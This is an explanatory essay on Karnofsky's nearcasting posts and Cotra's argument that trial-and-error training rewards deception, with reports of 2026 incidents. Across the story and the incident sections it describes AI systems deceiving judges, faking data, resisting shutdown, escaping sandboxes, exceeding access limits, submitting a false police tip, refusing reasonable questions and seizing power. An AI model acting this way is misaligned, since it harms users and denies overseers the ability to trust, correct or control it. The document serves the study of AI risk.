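# Holden Karnofsky's nearcasting posts: how competition to deploy AI could end in catastrophe, and what might prevent it

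## What nearcasting is, and which posts make up the series

AI strategy nearcasting is a way of reasoning about how to handle very powerful artificial intelligence. Someone using it assumes that such AI will arrive soon, in a world otherwise much like today's, and asks what the companies and governments involved should do. They don't try to predict when it will actually arrive or what else will have changed by then. Holden Karnofsky, an American grantmaker, introduced the method in *AI strategy nearcasting* (2022). Over the next seven months, he used it to work out how companies could end up deploying dangerous AI systems that seem safe, and what might prevent a catastrophe.

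### Karnofsky and his ties to AI companies

Around the time of the series, Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, co-founder of GiveWell and author of the blog Cold Takes (Dwarkesh Patel, *History's most important century*, Dwarkesh Podcast). GiveWell recommends charities based on evidence of what they achieve. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds causes where it thinks money might do the most good, and it made the risks of advanced AI a major priority in 2016. Its grants included $30 million to OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. It also employed researchers to examine the beliefs behind its spending. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls an early summary of the hypotheses they were investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Ajeya Cotra, whose work the nearcasting posts rely on heavily, contributed to that research.

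Karnofsky wrote for general readers on Cold Takes. The core of its AI writing is the series *The Most Important Century*, which argues that AI could speed up science and technology enough to make this century decisive for humanity's long-run future.

Karnofsky has long had personal ties to AI developers. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he named Dario Amodei and Chris Olah among the close friends whose technical advice had informed his view of how soon powerful AI might come. Both later helped to found Anthropic, now one of the leading AI companies, and Karnofsky joined it in 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is its co-founder and president. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, his marriage gives him a large financial stake in the company, and nobody could regard him as independent wherever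 he worked. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, has its own tie to him. In the notes to an earlier interview with him, it disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its largest financial supporter. By late October 2026 Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), and d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, refers to a trillion-dollar offering.

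Anthropic was founded in 2021, so the family connection already existed when Karnofsky wrote the nearcasting posts. He places much of his hope there in a careful company that stays at the frontier, which is the role Anthropic claims for itself. Readers may want to discount that hope somewhat, but he lays out all his reasoning, so they can check it without trusting him.

### The basic terms

In 2016, Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its consequences, as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He described three ways for a system to qualify. It could do everything that human scientists do in developing some technology that brings about such a change. It could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people. Or it could itself be the technology that brings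 about the change, as sufficiently advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be. The definition doesn't require consciousness or the full range of human abilities.

PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement") is the version that matters most in the nearcasting posts. It means AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Such a system could also help build its successors, since AI research is a science.

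Misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers did not intend. An AI can have an aim in this sense without wanting anything. A chess program, for example, aims at checkmate in that it picks moves by calculating which ones lead there.

The worry about misalignment comes from how developers build these systems. Karnofsky calls the method black-box trial and error and explains it in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. Developers start with an artificial neural network, a very large set of adjustable connections with random strengths, and give it a task. The network produces an attempt, at first nearly random. The training program scores it and strengthens or weakens connections to make better attempts more likely. After enough rounds the system does the task well, but its developers have only a mass of numbers and little idea why it works. Someone who inspects AlphaZero, a chess-playing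 system, will not find an instruction to control the centre of the board. Some readers objected that "trial and error" suggested blind guessing. Karnofsky kept the phrase because it was more intuitive, but granted that each trial also yields information about which way to adjust.

### Caution, competition and the case for a nearcast

Before the nearcasting posts, Karnofsky described two frames that lead to contradictory advice about what people should do, in the Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?*

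In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from building something like PASTA in a hurry. Karnofsky ranks a world controlled by misaligned AI as the worst. Slightly better, but still terrible, is a world where rival countries or coalitions use advanced technology to outpace or attack each other. The remedy is to slow down and cooperate, ideally for long enough that people can decide together what future they want. In the "competition" frame, what matters most is which government or company gets there first, and whether it is authoritarian, sensible or well-meaning. People who think this way may want to speed up a country or laboratory they trust, which people in the caution frame see as increasing the danger.

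Karnofsky took both frames seriously but feared that people would overrate competition. He thought people find it more stirring to help the good side win than to avert an impersonal accident, are too sure which side is good, and find speeding up AI exciting and lucrative. How to weigh the two frames depends heavily on how hard it is to build powerful AI that behaves as intended, and there was no agreement on that. He cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, in which some respondents put the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future below 5% and others put it above 95%.

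It is hard to say how serious the danger is when transformative AI may be decades away and everything around it may have changed by then. Karnofsky's nearcasts address this by assuming that the surrounding world has changed little. He modelled them on the election "nowcast" from FiveThirtyEight, a site that analysed opinion polls. The nowcast projected who would win if voters went to the polls that day, which is easier than projecting who will win months later. Karnofsky thought that imagining transformative AI arriving today was a bit too extreme, so he assumed a world "otherwise relatively similar to today's". In Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, he compares this to asking where a ship is pointing now before asking where it will end up.

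A nearcast plans for a case that Karnofsky thought possible, without forecasting that transformative AI is imminent. At the time of *How to make the best of the most important century?*, he put the odds of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He had three reasons for starting with the near-term case.

Karnofsky gives three reasons for nearcasting. First, it provides a starting point. Once people know which actions would help if transformative AI came soon, they can ask how a later arrival would change the answer. Second, thinking done in advance is more useful if transformative AI does come very soon, because nearcasting's assumptions are more likely to hold, there will be little time to react, and most people will not have prepared. Third, people who repeat the exercise every few years can learn from how their conclusions shift as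 the world changes. Karnofsky called this neither a great nor even a good feedback loop, but one of the few available in the field.

Karnofsky's main reservation about nearcasting was that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that the most impressive human knowledge has come largely from observation and experiment. He accepted that nearcasting would be far less trustworthy than good natural science and expected any nearcast to look rather silly in hindsight. He still thought the work was neglected. He thought the evidence that people are hopeless at long-range thinking was weaker than commonly believed, partly because earlier futurists rarely attached probabilities to their predictions. He also thought some broad themes can be predicted even when the details can't, just as one can predict decades of rising global temperature without knowing whether it will rain on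 a given day next month.

That comparison is a little generous, because climate projections rest on physical models that scientists have checked against a long record of measurements, and no such model exists for the strategy of AI companies. One reader of the first post made a related complaint about the name "nearcasting". The reader wrote that nowcasting is respected because it has a record of success and decent feedback, whereas this exercise has poor feedback and is "a different analytical beast". The reader proposed "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. The complaint is fair, and "scenario planning" describes the method better. But it doesn't weaken the case for doing the exercise, since Karnofsky had already conceded that the feedback was weak.

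### The posts in order

Karnofsky presented the technical posts as one series, under the heading *AI Strategy Nearcasting*. They appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites where people who work on AI risk discuss it in detail. The posts on Cold Takes were for people with no background in the subject. The core posts, with the question that each one takes up, are these:

- 25 August 2022, for the forums: *AI strategy nearcasting*. How can anyone think usefully about transformative AI without knowing when it will come?
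- 29 August 2022, for the forums: *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022). What could a leading company do to make its own systems behave as intended, and would it work?
- Autumn 2022, for the forums: *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*. When and how should that company release powerful AI, given that it cannot be sure how safe its systems are or how close its rivals have come?
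- 22 December 2022, on Cold Takes: *Racing through a minefield* (2022). The same question about release, for general readers.
- 13 January 2023, on Cold Takes: *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023). What would failure look like if people did test their systems and did respond to problems, but not well enough?
- March 2023, for the forums: *Success without dignity*. Could the world avoid an AI takeover even if the effort to prevent one hardly grew from its size at the time?

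*Racing through a minefield* condenses the deployment analysis, as Karnofsky says in the piece. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* is the popular counterpart to the August post on alignment. It reduces a long catalogue of techniques to three hopes: reading a system's aims from its internal state, building systems with deliberate limits, and using some AI systems to supervise others. The catastrophe story draws on several earlier pieces rather than condensing one forum post. Much of it retells, as a sequence of events, their arguments about why AI might come to aim at defeating humanity and why safety is hard to measure. Karnofsky groups the story with those pieces in his guide to the AI writing on Cold Takes.

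*Success without dignity* responds to Karnofsky's own earlier posts. Besides the failure story, he had written two success stories, one in which powerful AI arrives gradually and one in which it arrives more suddenly. Both relied on a leading laboratory and a standards-and-monitoring organisation making many good choices, and he wanted to know what hope remained if they did not.

### The Magma scenario

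The technical posts of 2022 all centre on the same fictional company, Magma, whose name Karnofsky took from Cotra. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they could build something like PASTA within about a year. They would use what Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks, a form of trial and error in which people in effect give a system a thumbs up or thumbs down on many kinds of work until it becomes very good at earning approval. Karnofsky also adopts Cotra's argument that, without specific countermeasures, this method would probably produce systems that try to overpower humanity.

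In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma can release a system 6 to 24 months later than it otherwise would, and spend the time on safety, without much fear that a competitor will deploy something similar and less safe in the meantime. This may be because Magma is well ahead in money, talent or algorithms, or because its closest competitors are about as careful as it is. It is seriously doubtful whether a real company could count on such a margin. The figure covers only the head start of Magma's first transformative systems, and the scenario as a whole could last longer if the company keeps its lead.

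The rest of the world has changed little. Neural networks may have better designs, but developers still train them by trial and error and understand little of what goes on inside them. AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial effect on the economy, but it has not automated science or given anyone the power to dominate everyone else. Economic growth is below 30% a year, which Karnofsky puts at very roughly ten times the current rate.

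Karnofsky describes all this in the present tense and with few caveats, so sentences quoted out of context can mislead. When he writes that the alignment problem is difficult, he means difficult in the scenario he finds easiest to imagine, as he explains at the outset.

Two of the assumptions together imply a very fast transition. If the world still looks familiar a year before transformative AI, nearly all of the upheaval must come after that point. A slower transition would already be visible by then in faster growth or in laboratories where machines did much of the research. Karnofsky expected the real transition to be much faster than most people imagine, but not that fast, and he named this as a key way in which reality would probably differ from his scenario. He kept the assumption because it is easier to think through one major decision about one very powerful system than many decisions,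 each about a system slightly more capable and dangerous than those already on sale. He also thought that if transformative AI arrived early, the transition would probably be fast.

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) criticises this kind of planning. It argues that worlds which change little before the most powerful AI arrives get too much attention, in part because they are easier to picture. AI might first transform the economy and bring different people to power, or it might first improve how governments and the public find things out and coordinate. Advice that suits a world like today's could then be wrong. Forethought's researchers do not think it clearly mistaken to concentrate on worlds with little prior change, but they doubt that people can do as much good there as advocates of that focus suppose.

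Karnofsky meant to relax his assumptions later, so the dispute is partly over whether people who plan this way ever do so. The objection is strongest against the parts of his series that depend on present institutions, such as what a monitoring agency could persuade governments to do. It is weaker against his account of how trial-and-error training affects a system's aims, because a company that trained its systems the same way would face much the same problem in a richer or stranger world.

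## The story of stumbling into catastrophe, stage by stage

In the Cold Takes post *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, companies test their AI systems and respond to the problems they find, but misaligned AI still takes control of the world. Karnofsky called this his default picture of how things would go if people paid little attention to the risks. He wrote it to help readers visualise the danger, and warned that the details were very unlikely to match the future.

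### From customer service to loss of control

The story begins a few years before transformative AI, when companies use AI for profitable but unremarkable work such as customer service. Developers train the systems to imitate transcripts of successful conversations, then improve them using customers' ratings. The systems are far too limited to plot against anyone, but some give false information about products, explain how to do something dangerous, or insult people. Others refuse to answer reasonable questions, because their developers penalised harmful answers so heavily that refusing became the easiest way to avoid a penalty.

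Developers respond by deliberately provoking bad answers, penalising them and rewarding better ones. The faults become much rarer, and some people conclude that the market will make AI safe, since nobody can sell a product that misbehaves. Karnofsky worries that this training corrects only the faults developers can see. They still don't know how it has changed the system internally, though that matters little for customer-service software.

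So far, Karnofsky has more or less described the world of January 2023. In the next stage, AI becomes about as useful to many research teams as a top human scientist. It writes papers on AI almost unaided and does much of the work of designing better chips. It also helps with safety research, but that field gets far less money and attention, so AI becomes more powerful faster than it becomes safer. Companies also start giving AI open-ended instructions, such as to design a car that outsells all others. When the results disappoint, they train the systems further, rewarding whatever looks like success to human judges.

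More serious incidents follow. AI systems write up new algorithms using faked data, and companies use them for a while before someone discovers that they improve nothing. Systems assigned to make money break into other people's bank accounts. Some systems form relationships with the people training them and manipulate those people into giving better ratings, running more copies or refusing to shut them off.

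The companies do what worked before, which is to train against the bad behaviour and simulate more situations in which it might occur. As far as anyone can tell, the incidents become less frequent. But in the story this training mostly makes the systems better at avoiding discovery. It also makes them plan further ahead, because to score well a system has to allow for people discovering and penalising a theft long after it happened. Karnofsky describes a shift from stealing at every opportunity to stealing only when the system can get away with it permanently, which it could do by making sure that humans can never again penalise anything.

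Companies then deploy AI everywhere. It manages corporate finances, helps politicians draft laws and directs fleets of military drones, and other AI systems do much of the work of building it. Digital neuroscience, Karnofsky's term for reading a system's aims from its internal state, begins to work. The readings often suggest that a system seeks as much power as possible and behaves well only where humans might catch it misbehaving. Some people think the readings are unreliable, and others point out that plenty of humans want power without being likely to take over the world.

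By now the incidents are alarming. An AI steals a huge sum from a bank after the bank's own AI systems switch off its security, and all of these AIs had apparently coordinated in code. A new party for AI rights takes over a small country. Some companies keep building servers and robot-run factories, and nobody can say what they are for. Many people call for an immediate halt, but others dismiss the incidents as anomalies and insist that their country must stay ahead. By the time anyone has diagnosed one incident, developers have already greatly improved on the AI behind it. AI systems come to run whole companies and then countries by bribing or threatening people or by using force. In the end humans either die out or survive with no say in what happens. Karnofsky does not claim to know what the AI systems would do with their power.

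### The argument between A and B

Before the story reaches mass deployment, Karnofsky includes a debate between A, who wants to keep going, and B, who wants to slow down. A is pleased because their company could soon build a model ten times as big as the current best. Similar debates happen at many companies throughout the story, and people usually side with A.

A's main evidence is a chart showing that concerning incidents have become extremely rare, and are rarer still in more powerful models. A concludes that a big enough model should have practically none. B answers that more capable systems might just be better at not getting caught. B also points out that the company's digital neuroscientists spent about a week studying one AI that had stolen money and still couldn't explain why.

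When A asks for evidence that the systems are hiding anything, B has none. B argues instead that the company is imposing a risk of catastrophe on the whole world, so it should be confident that the risk is low before it continues. Most of the debate depends on who has the burden of proof. A's chart is a reasonable defence if critics have to prove that a system is dangerous, but it is not enough if the developer has to prove that the system is safe, because the chart would look the same whether the systems had become honest or just careful not to get caught.

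A finds a weak point in B's position by asking how anyone could be confident that the risk is low. B suggests digital neuroscience, which A calls speculative, and then "some other stuff", which A calls expensive, difficult and speculative. B is demanding proof that nobody yet knows how to give, which in practice could mean stopping for an unknown length of time.

B then asks for less. B suggests lobbying the government to regulate every developer, but A says that competitors would race ahead in the meantime and that other countries would catch up. B asks for security tight enough to keep out a foreign state's spies, but A says that security is already intense and that stricter measures, such as servers cut off from the internet, would take too long. A also refuses to spend a larger share of the company's budget on safety research.

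These refusals are hard to reconcile with A's own arguments. If the great danger is that a hostile country will catch up, A should be eager to stop that country's spies from copying the company's model. A also calls digital neuroscience too speculative to rely on while refusing the funding that might make it less speculative. Competition explains these choices better than A's stated confidence in the safety training does, because every precaution B suggests would take up the company's time or staff.

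Karnofsky's sympathies are with B, though, and he doesn't give A the best arguments. A never mentions the diseases AI might cure or anything else people would lose by waiting. Boaz Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) offers a stronger case against stopping. Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks a pause on new models could intensify competition if companies could still sell their existing ones, since each would try to win customers before the pause ended. Inspectors might also struggle to tell safety research from work that makes AI more powerful, and a pause could protect today's leading companies from challengers. Barak still wants a verified pause to be among the options. He finds B's reason for one the most compelling, which is that it would give safety research time to catch up.

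### Catastrophe from AI that works as intended

Karnofsky wrote that his argument for worrying about misaligned AI was not "anywhere near watertight". Rewarding good behaviour might be enough to produce systems that act as people would want if they knew everything the AI knew. He thought the future would look a lot brighter in that case, but described several ways the rush to deploy AI could still end badly.

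An authoritarian government might build powerful AI itself or steal it. Karnofsky believed that a lead of a few months could put its technology effectively centuries ahead of everyone else's. The government could then watch and defeat its enemies anywhere and keep its rulers alive indefinitely, which might make its control permanent.

Other dangers come from companies selling AI to anyone who wants it. People might deploy so many AI propagandists that nobody could tell what was true. They might also have AI scientists develop weapons that nobody could defend against, so that almost anyone could do enormous harm. Karnofsky had no idea whether such weapons were possible, but did not want to find out through rushed deployment. Scientists might also create digital people, minds that run on computers, before the law gave them any rights. Those digital people would then be the property of whoever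 made them. In all these cases, the least cautious people tend to have the most influence on the outcome.

Barak shares the fear of authoritarian control but thinks it could also arise inside a democracy. A government that wants to pursue its opponents currently depends on officials who might refuse, resign or talk to the press, and AI systems would do none of these things. He is more hopeful than Karnofsky about cybersecurity, where he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers because it makes software flaws easier to find and fix. He is less sure about biological weapons.

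Barak's essay also shows a difficulty with treating all these dangers together. Restricting access to the best models makes them harder for a terrorist to misuse, but it also concentrates power in the few companies and officials who still have them. So someone who mainly fears stolen models and someone who mainly fears tyranny at home might want opposite policies on access, even if both accept everything on Karnofsky's list.

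### Which parts of the story matter

Much of the misaligned-AI story could be wrong without affecting its conclusion. Nothing depends on customer service, the AI-rights party or the mysterious factories. The conclusion needs roughly four claims:

1. Trial-and-error training gives powerful AI systems ambitious aims that their developers did not intend.
2. Training against the resulting misbehaviour teaches the systems to hide it more than it removes those aims.
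3. Companies keep building and using more powerful systems despite the doubts.
4. The systems become able to overpower humanity before people correct the problem.

It matters that this list is short, because every added detail makes a story easier to picture but can only lower the chance that all of it comes true. People who judge a detailed story likelier than a less detailed version of it commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. If each of the four claims has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is about 24%. For a story of a dozen specific events with the same odds, the chance is about 1.4%. These figures are only an illustration, but they show why readers should judge the four claims and not the plot. Even the short version requires several uncertain things to go wrong together.

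In an earlier essay, *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano likewise concedes that any precise vision of catastrophe, including his own, is bound to be highly unlikely. He describes two kinds of failure. In the first, which doesn't require any AI to plot, AI makes society much better at achieving whatever is easy to measure. Police forces, for instance, reduce reported crimes by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. People gradually lose the ability to steer towards what they care about. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, and these do well because behaving helpfully is a good way to gain influence. They cooperate until some crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, when many automated systems fail together and people cannot recover.

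Karnofsky's story is closer to the second kind, but A's chart belongs to the first. The number of known incidents is easy to measure and reduce, and the company comes to treat it as though it were safety. Mass deployment may also be less essential than Karnofsky's plot makes it seem, since Christiano thought that if AI improved fast enough, much the same problems would arise inside a single laboratory. Karnofsky himself thought that progress might be too explosive for the world to get even as many warnings as his story contains.

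One reader of Karnofsky's post thought that ordinary engineering would stop the chain of events much earlier. To keep an AI from faking data about a new algorithm, a company could have a separate program run the algorithm and put the real results in the report. An AI that picks stocks doesn't need to be able to hack into banks. Karnofsky replied that such arrangements are slower and more complicated than telling an AI what you want and giving it a web browser. Companies will accept the extra work while AI is unreliable, because otherwise the results are useless. As AI improves, that commercial reason fades, and only worry about hidden risks remains to justify the work. The reader's remedies could therefore work, but only if companies keep using them after they stop seeming necessary.

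### Would there be time to correct mistakes?

The fourth claim depends on speed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned buildings and working methods around it. New AI methods likewise have to be turned into products, which organisations then have to learn to use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes could do serious harm, because of safety concerns and regulation. If they are right, society would meet the problems one at a time and have years to fix each.

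One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples is less reassuring. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One reason was that its data included whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why organisations are slow to trust complicated models. But hospitals adopted this one before anyone found the fault, even though errors in their field can kill.

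The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of the essay's claims, beginning with the idea that advanced AI would spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor later narrowed the scope of that argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, explaining that slow adoption supports their view of the labour market, while their view of misuse rests on a separate argument about making society resilient. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon manage most companies' finances, but it is much weaker evidence about AI companies themselves, which can use a new system as soon as they have built it.

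The important question there is how far AI is already speeding up AI research, and in late 2026 Google DeepMind gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. On 30 November, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reported that DeepMind attributed Gemini's latest advances to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. It also reported that AI agents already controlled part of the computing power used to develop the next models.

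Both accounts could be true. AI might do much of the work behind each advance without making advances come faster, if each is harder to achieve than the last. The company was also addressing different audiences, with reason to sound measured in a safety report and impressive when publicizing a new model. In Karnofsky's story, progress actually speeds up. The company denied this in its October report, and its November statement does not measure it. So the evidence shows AI taking over parts of the research, as in his story, but does not yet show progress becoming too fast for the people in charge to control.

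### Warning signs in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 resembled the story's middle stages and offer some evidence about how companies respond to warnings. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then searched its records and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

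It later found a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in all four cases Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. This only partly excuses the models, because when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and attacked anyway. But Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. The models kept to the exercises they had been given, and in some cases they tried to stop the task.

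In October Anthropic disclosed milder cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessing data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

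The best-known case happened on 18 July. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came across an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It filled in the police tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude's instructions forbade logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A capable system had a browser and a list of written rules, with no hard barrier to stop it from contacting the police, which is the shortcut Karnofsky predicted in his reply to the reader.

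These events only partly match Karnofsky's story. Like his faked data and bank thefts, they involve AI doing unintended and sometimes deceptive things during an assigned task. They don't show AI systems secretly coordinating towards aims of their own. Barak, writing in July, called the current pattern "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model may cheat at its task or pursue it too aggressively, but doesn't pretend to do the task while working towards something unrelated. If that is right, developers can still use some AI systems to monitor others, because the monitors won't conspire with the systems they are watching. Barak offers this as an impression and accepts that scheming could emerge in more capable models, though he expects careful monitoring to reveal it.

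Some tests have already produced behaviour that comes close to that description. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog include agents that altered records, hid a change to some code or coached a human proxy, and in some cases the model pursued a motive of its own against the user's instructions. Anthropic also reports substantial progress in reducing bad behaviour in an earlier test involving blackmail. A would put that sort of improvement on the chart, but it doesn't settle B's question.

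The companies responded more seriously than the fictional ones in Karnofsky's story, which mostly retrain their systems and carry on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that detects when a model is trying to escape a test or has unexpectedly reached the internet, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This can work even if the model's aims are bad. After the October cases, Bot Mutiny reports, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing models to selected partners first and slowing or pausing some training and releases, though neither company was stopping altogether.

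Anthropic's detection was less impressive. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports the police's complaint that Anthropic took two months to report the false tip. The fourth cybersecurity incident dated from January, but Anthropic found the transcripts only in August, after its first search had missed them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and by August the company had the more advanced Mythos 5. In Karnofsky's scene, developers have already moved on by the time they understand an incident. This can happen at the ordinary pace of 2026, without an explosion in AI research, and with a model that isn't hiding anything.

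Karnofsky has raised the possibility that smaller disasters could make companies and regulators far more careful, which is more hopeful than his story allows. The events of 2026 give this some support, since even incidents that did little damage led to real changes. But none of those changes required a company to give up its lead over rivals, so the events don't show that one would do so for the sake of safety.

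A useful warning might also never come, for two reasons. Christiano thought that people who dealt well with small failures might never see a medium-sized one, and so might never become willing to take costly measures. Barak worries about overreaction. He thinks that if AI turns out badly, the most likely cause is a "hot mess" of several problems at once. In his example, terrorists use AI in a serious but limited attack, and the US government panics and restricts all new models to AI laboratories and national security work. China starts a secret project, rumours spread about what each side has built, and eventually one of them strikes first while it believes it is ahead. The government's caution after the attack leaves the most powerful AI under secret control and pushes the two countries towards war.

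## Why a system that passes its tests may still be dangerous

B's worry that AI systems are only getting better at hiding their misbehaviour rests on an argument by Ajeya Cotra. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published in July 2022, about a month before the first nearcasting post, describes how a company could train an AI to pass every safety test the company can devise and still end up with one that tries to overthrow humanity. Karnofsky retold the argument for general readers in the Cold Takes post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*.

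### How training could reward deception

In Cotra's version of the scenario, Magma trains a single model called Alex to do any research a scientist could do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then learns to imitate people, and then practises a wide range of tasks for reward. Some rewards are automatic, such as the score in a game, but many depend on how good the work looks to human judges.

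Cotra assumed that this kind of training is enough to produce transformative AI, that companies build the most powerful models they can, and that they take only obvious precautions against a takeover. If all three assumptions held, she thought a takeover was more likely than not. She made the two about companies to find out what would happen without special effort, so that people could discuss what effort was needed, and she didn't necessarily believe them.

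When judges believe something false, Alex scores lower for the true answer than for the one they expect. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score better by keeping quiet. Judges also tend to underrate rare disasters and slow, diffuse harms, so a plan that looks efficient can outscore a safer one.

Alex would understand all this, because it can't automate AI research without knowing how people train models like itself. Cotra compares it to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks. The best-scoring strategy is to play the training game, which means being honest and helpful except where deception scores better. Cotra worries that training has taught Alex some strategy other than honesty, and that nobody knows what that strategy will lead to in new circumstances. She doesn't think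 a few white lies and some flattery would themselves be a catastrophe, since people treat their bosses and customers this way all the time.

If Magma hired more thoughtful judges, Alex would do best by finding those judges' blind spots. If it set traps and penalised Alex for falling into them, Alex would do best by estimating how likely a situation is to be a trap. Honesty would earn as much reward as playing the training game only if Alex never met a case in training where it could see that dishonesty would earn more. If Magma penalised a failed attempt to seize power, Alex might learn to wait for a better chance, as the systems in Karnofsky's story do.

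Magma then releases hundreds of thousands or millions of copies, whose research makes later copies faster and more numerous. Cotra compares the staff to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of the next three centuries. The staff can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward broad results such as profits. Eventually the copies could get more reward by taking permanent control of their own rewards than by pleasing humans. If they want something other than reward, taking control would still help them get it, because humans could no longer retrain them or switch them off.

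Cotra considers whether Alex might sincerely want to help people. She argues that even a helpful Alex would have had to play the training game to score well, so it would have behaved the same as an Alex with a quite different aim. Training therefore gives little reason to expect a helpful Alex. But she concedes that a drive to help would have earned reward early on, before Alex understood its situation, which makes it more likely than an aim picked at random.

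Cotra is less convincing on the objection that Alex might have scruples, since most people with ambitious goals don't pursue them violently. She replies that Alex would be under the near-absolute control of a group that doesn't share its values, and that submitting to this would be more like Stockholm syndrome than ordinary decency. Her reply assumes that Alex's values already conflict with ours, which is much of what is in dispute. Cotra wasn't confident of her conclusion, and she expected real AI to develop more gradually than Alex does.

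### Four limits on what tests can show

Karnofsky wished that AI safety research were more like car safety research. A crash test gives a good idea of what will happen on the road, and if it misses something, the usual result is a handful of accidents and a recall. His Cold Takes post *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives four reasons why tests of AI may be much less informative.

Karnofsky names the Lance Armstrong problem after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while drug testers caught many of his rivals. Investigators later found that Armstrong had run an exceptionally sophisticated doping programme. B raises the same problem about A's chart, since an AI with fewer known incidents may have become better at deceiving people, or only better at judging when they would catch it. Karnofsky sees some value in an AI that behaves whenever it might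 get caught, because frequent audits during real use could then prevent a lot of deception.

The King Lear problem would remain even if the AI were behaving well. Lear's two elder daughters flattered him while he was deciding who would inherit his kingdom, and showed their contempt once they had it. Similarly, a company can observe an AI while people are able to retrain it or shut it down, but can't safely observe what it does with a real chance to remove people from power permanently. Karnofsky compares this to Volkswagen's diesel engines, which turned on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. He guessed that regulators discovered this by testing cars on the road and studying the device responsible. Nobody can run an equivalent road test for world takeover, and an AI's inner workings are much harder to understand.

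The lab mice problem is that safety in a weak system may be weak evidence of safety in a stronger one. When Karnofsky wrote, AI could hardly deceive its supervisors, so studying deception was like studying human medicine using only mice. He expected this difficulty to pass, but feared that by then companies would be copying human-level systems as fast as they could. He therefore wanted researchers to train deceptive systems on purpose while such systems were still fairly harmless. The problem has eased a good deal since, because researchers now have models that mislead people, as the 2026 incidents show.

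The "first contact" problem concerns AI far more capable than humans. Such systems might coordinate so well that having one supervise another would be useless, or they might reason with concepts that no person could learn. Methods that work on human-level AI could then fail without anyone noticing. Karnofsky was unsure whether AI would reach this point. He added that a world with huge numbers of human-level systems might also be too strange and fast-moving to prepare for.

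Testing is still useful despite these four problems. If a company catches an AI deceiving someone during a test, it has learned something important. The problems only make a pass weaker evidence that the AI is safe.

### What a falling incident count is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance (an illustrative figure) that its new model is concealing dangerous aims. Out of 100 such models, 20 would be concealing dangerous aims and 80 would be safe.

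The company trains the model against bad behaviour, and the number of incidents falls. If this fall is equally likely whether the model is safe or concealing bad behaviour, it doesn't help to tell which is true. A 20% chance that the model is concealing bad behaviour remains 20%, however large the fall.

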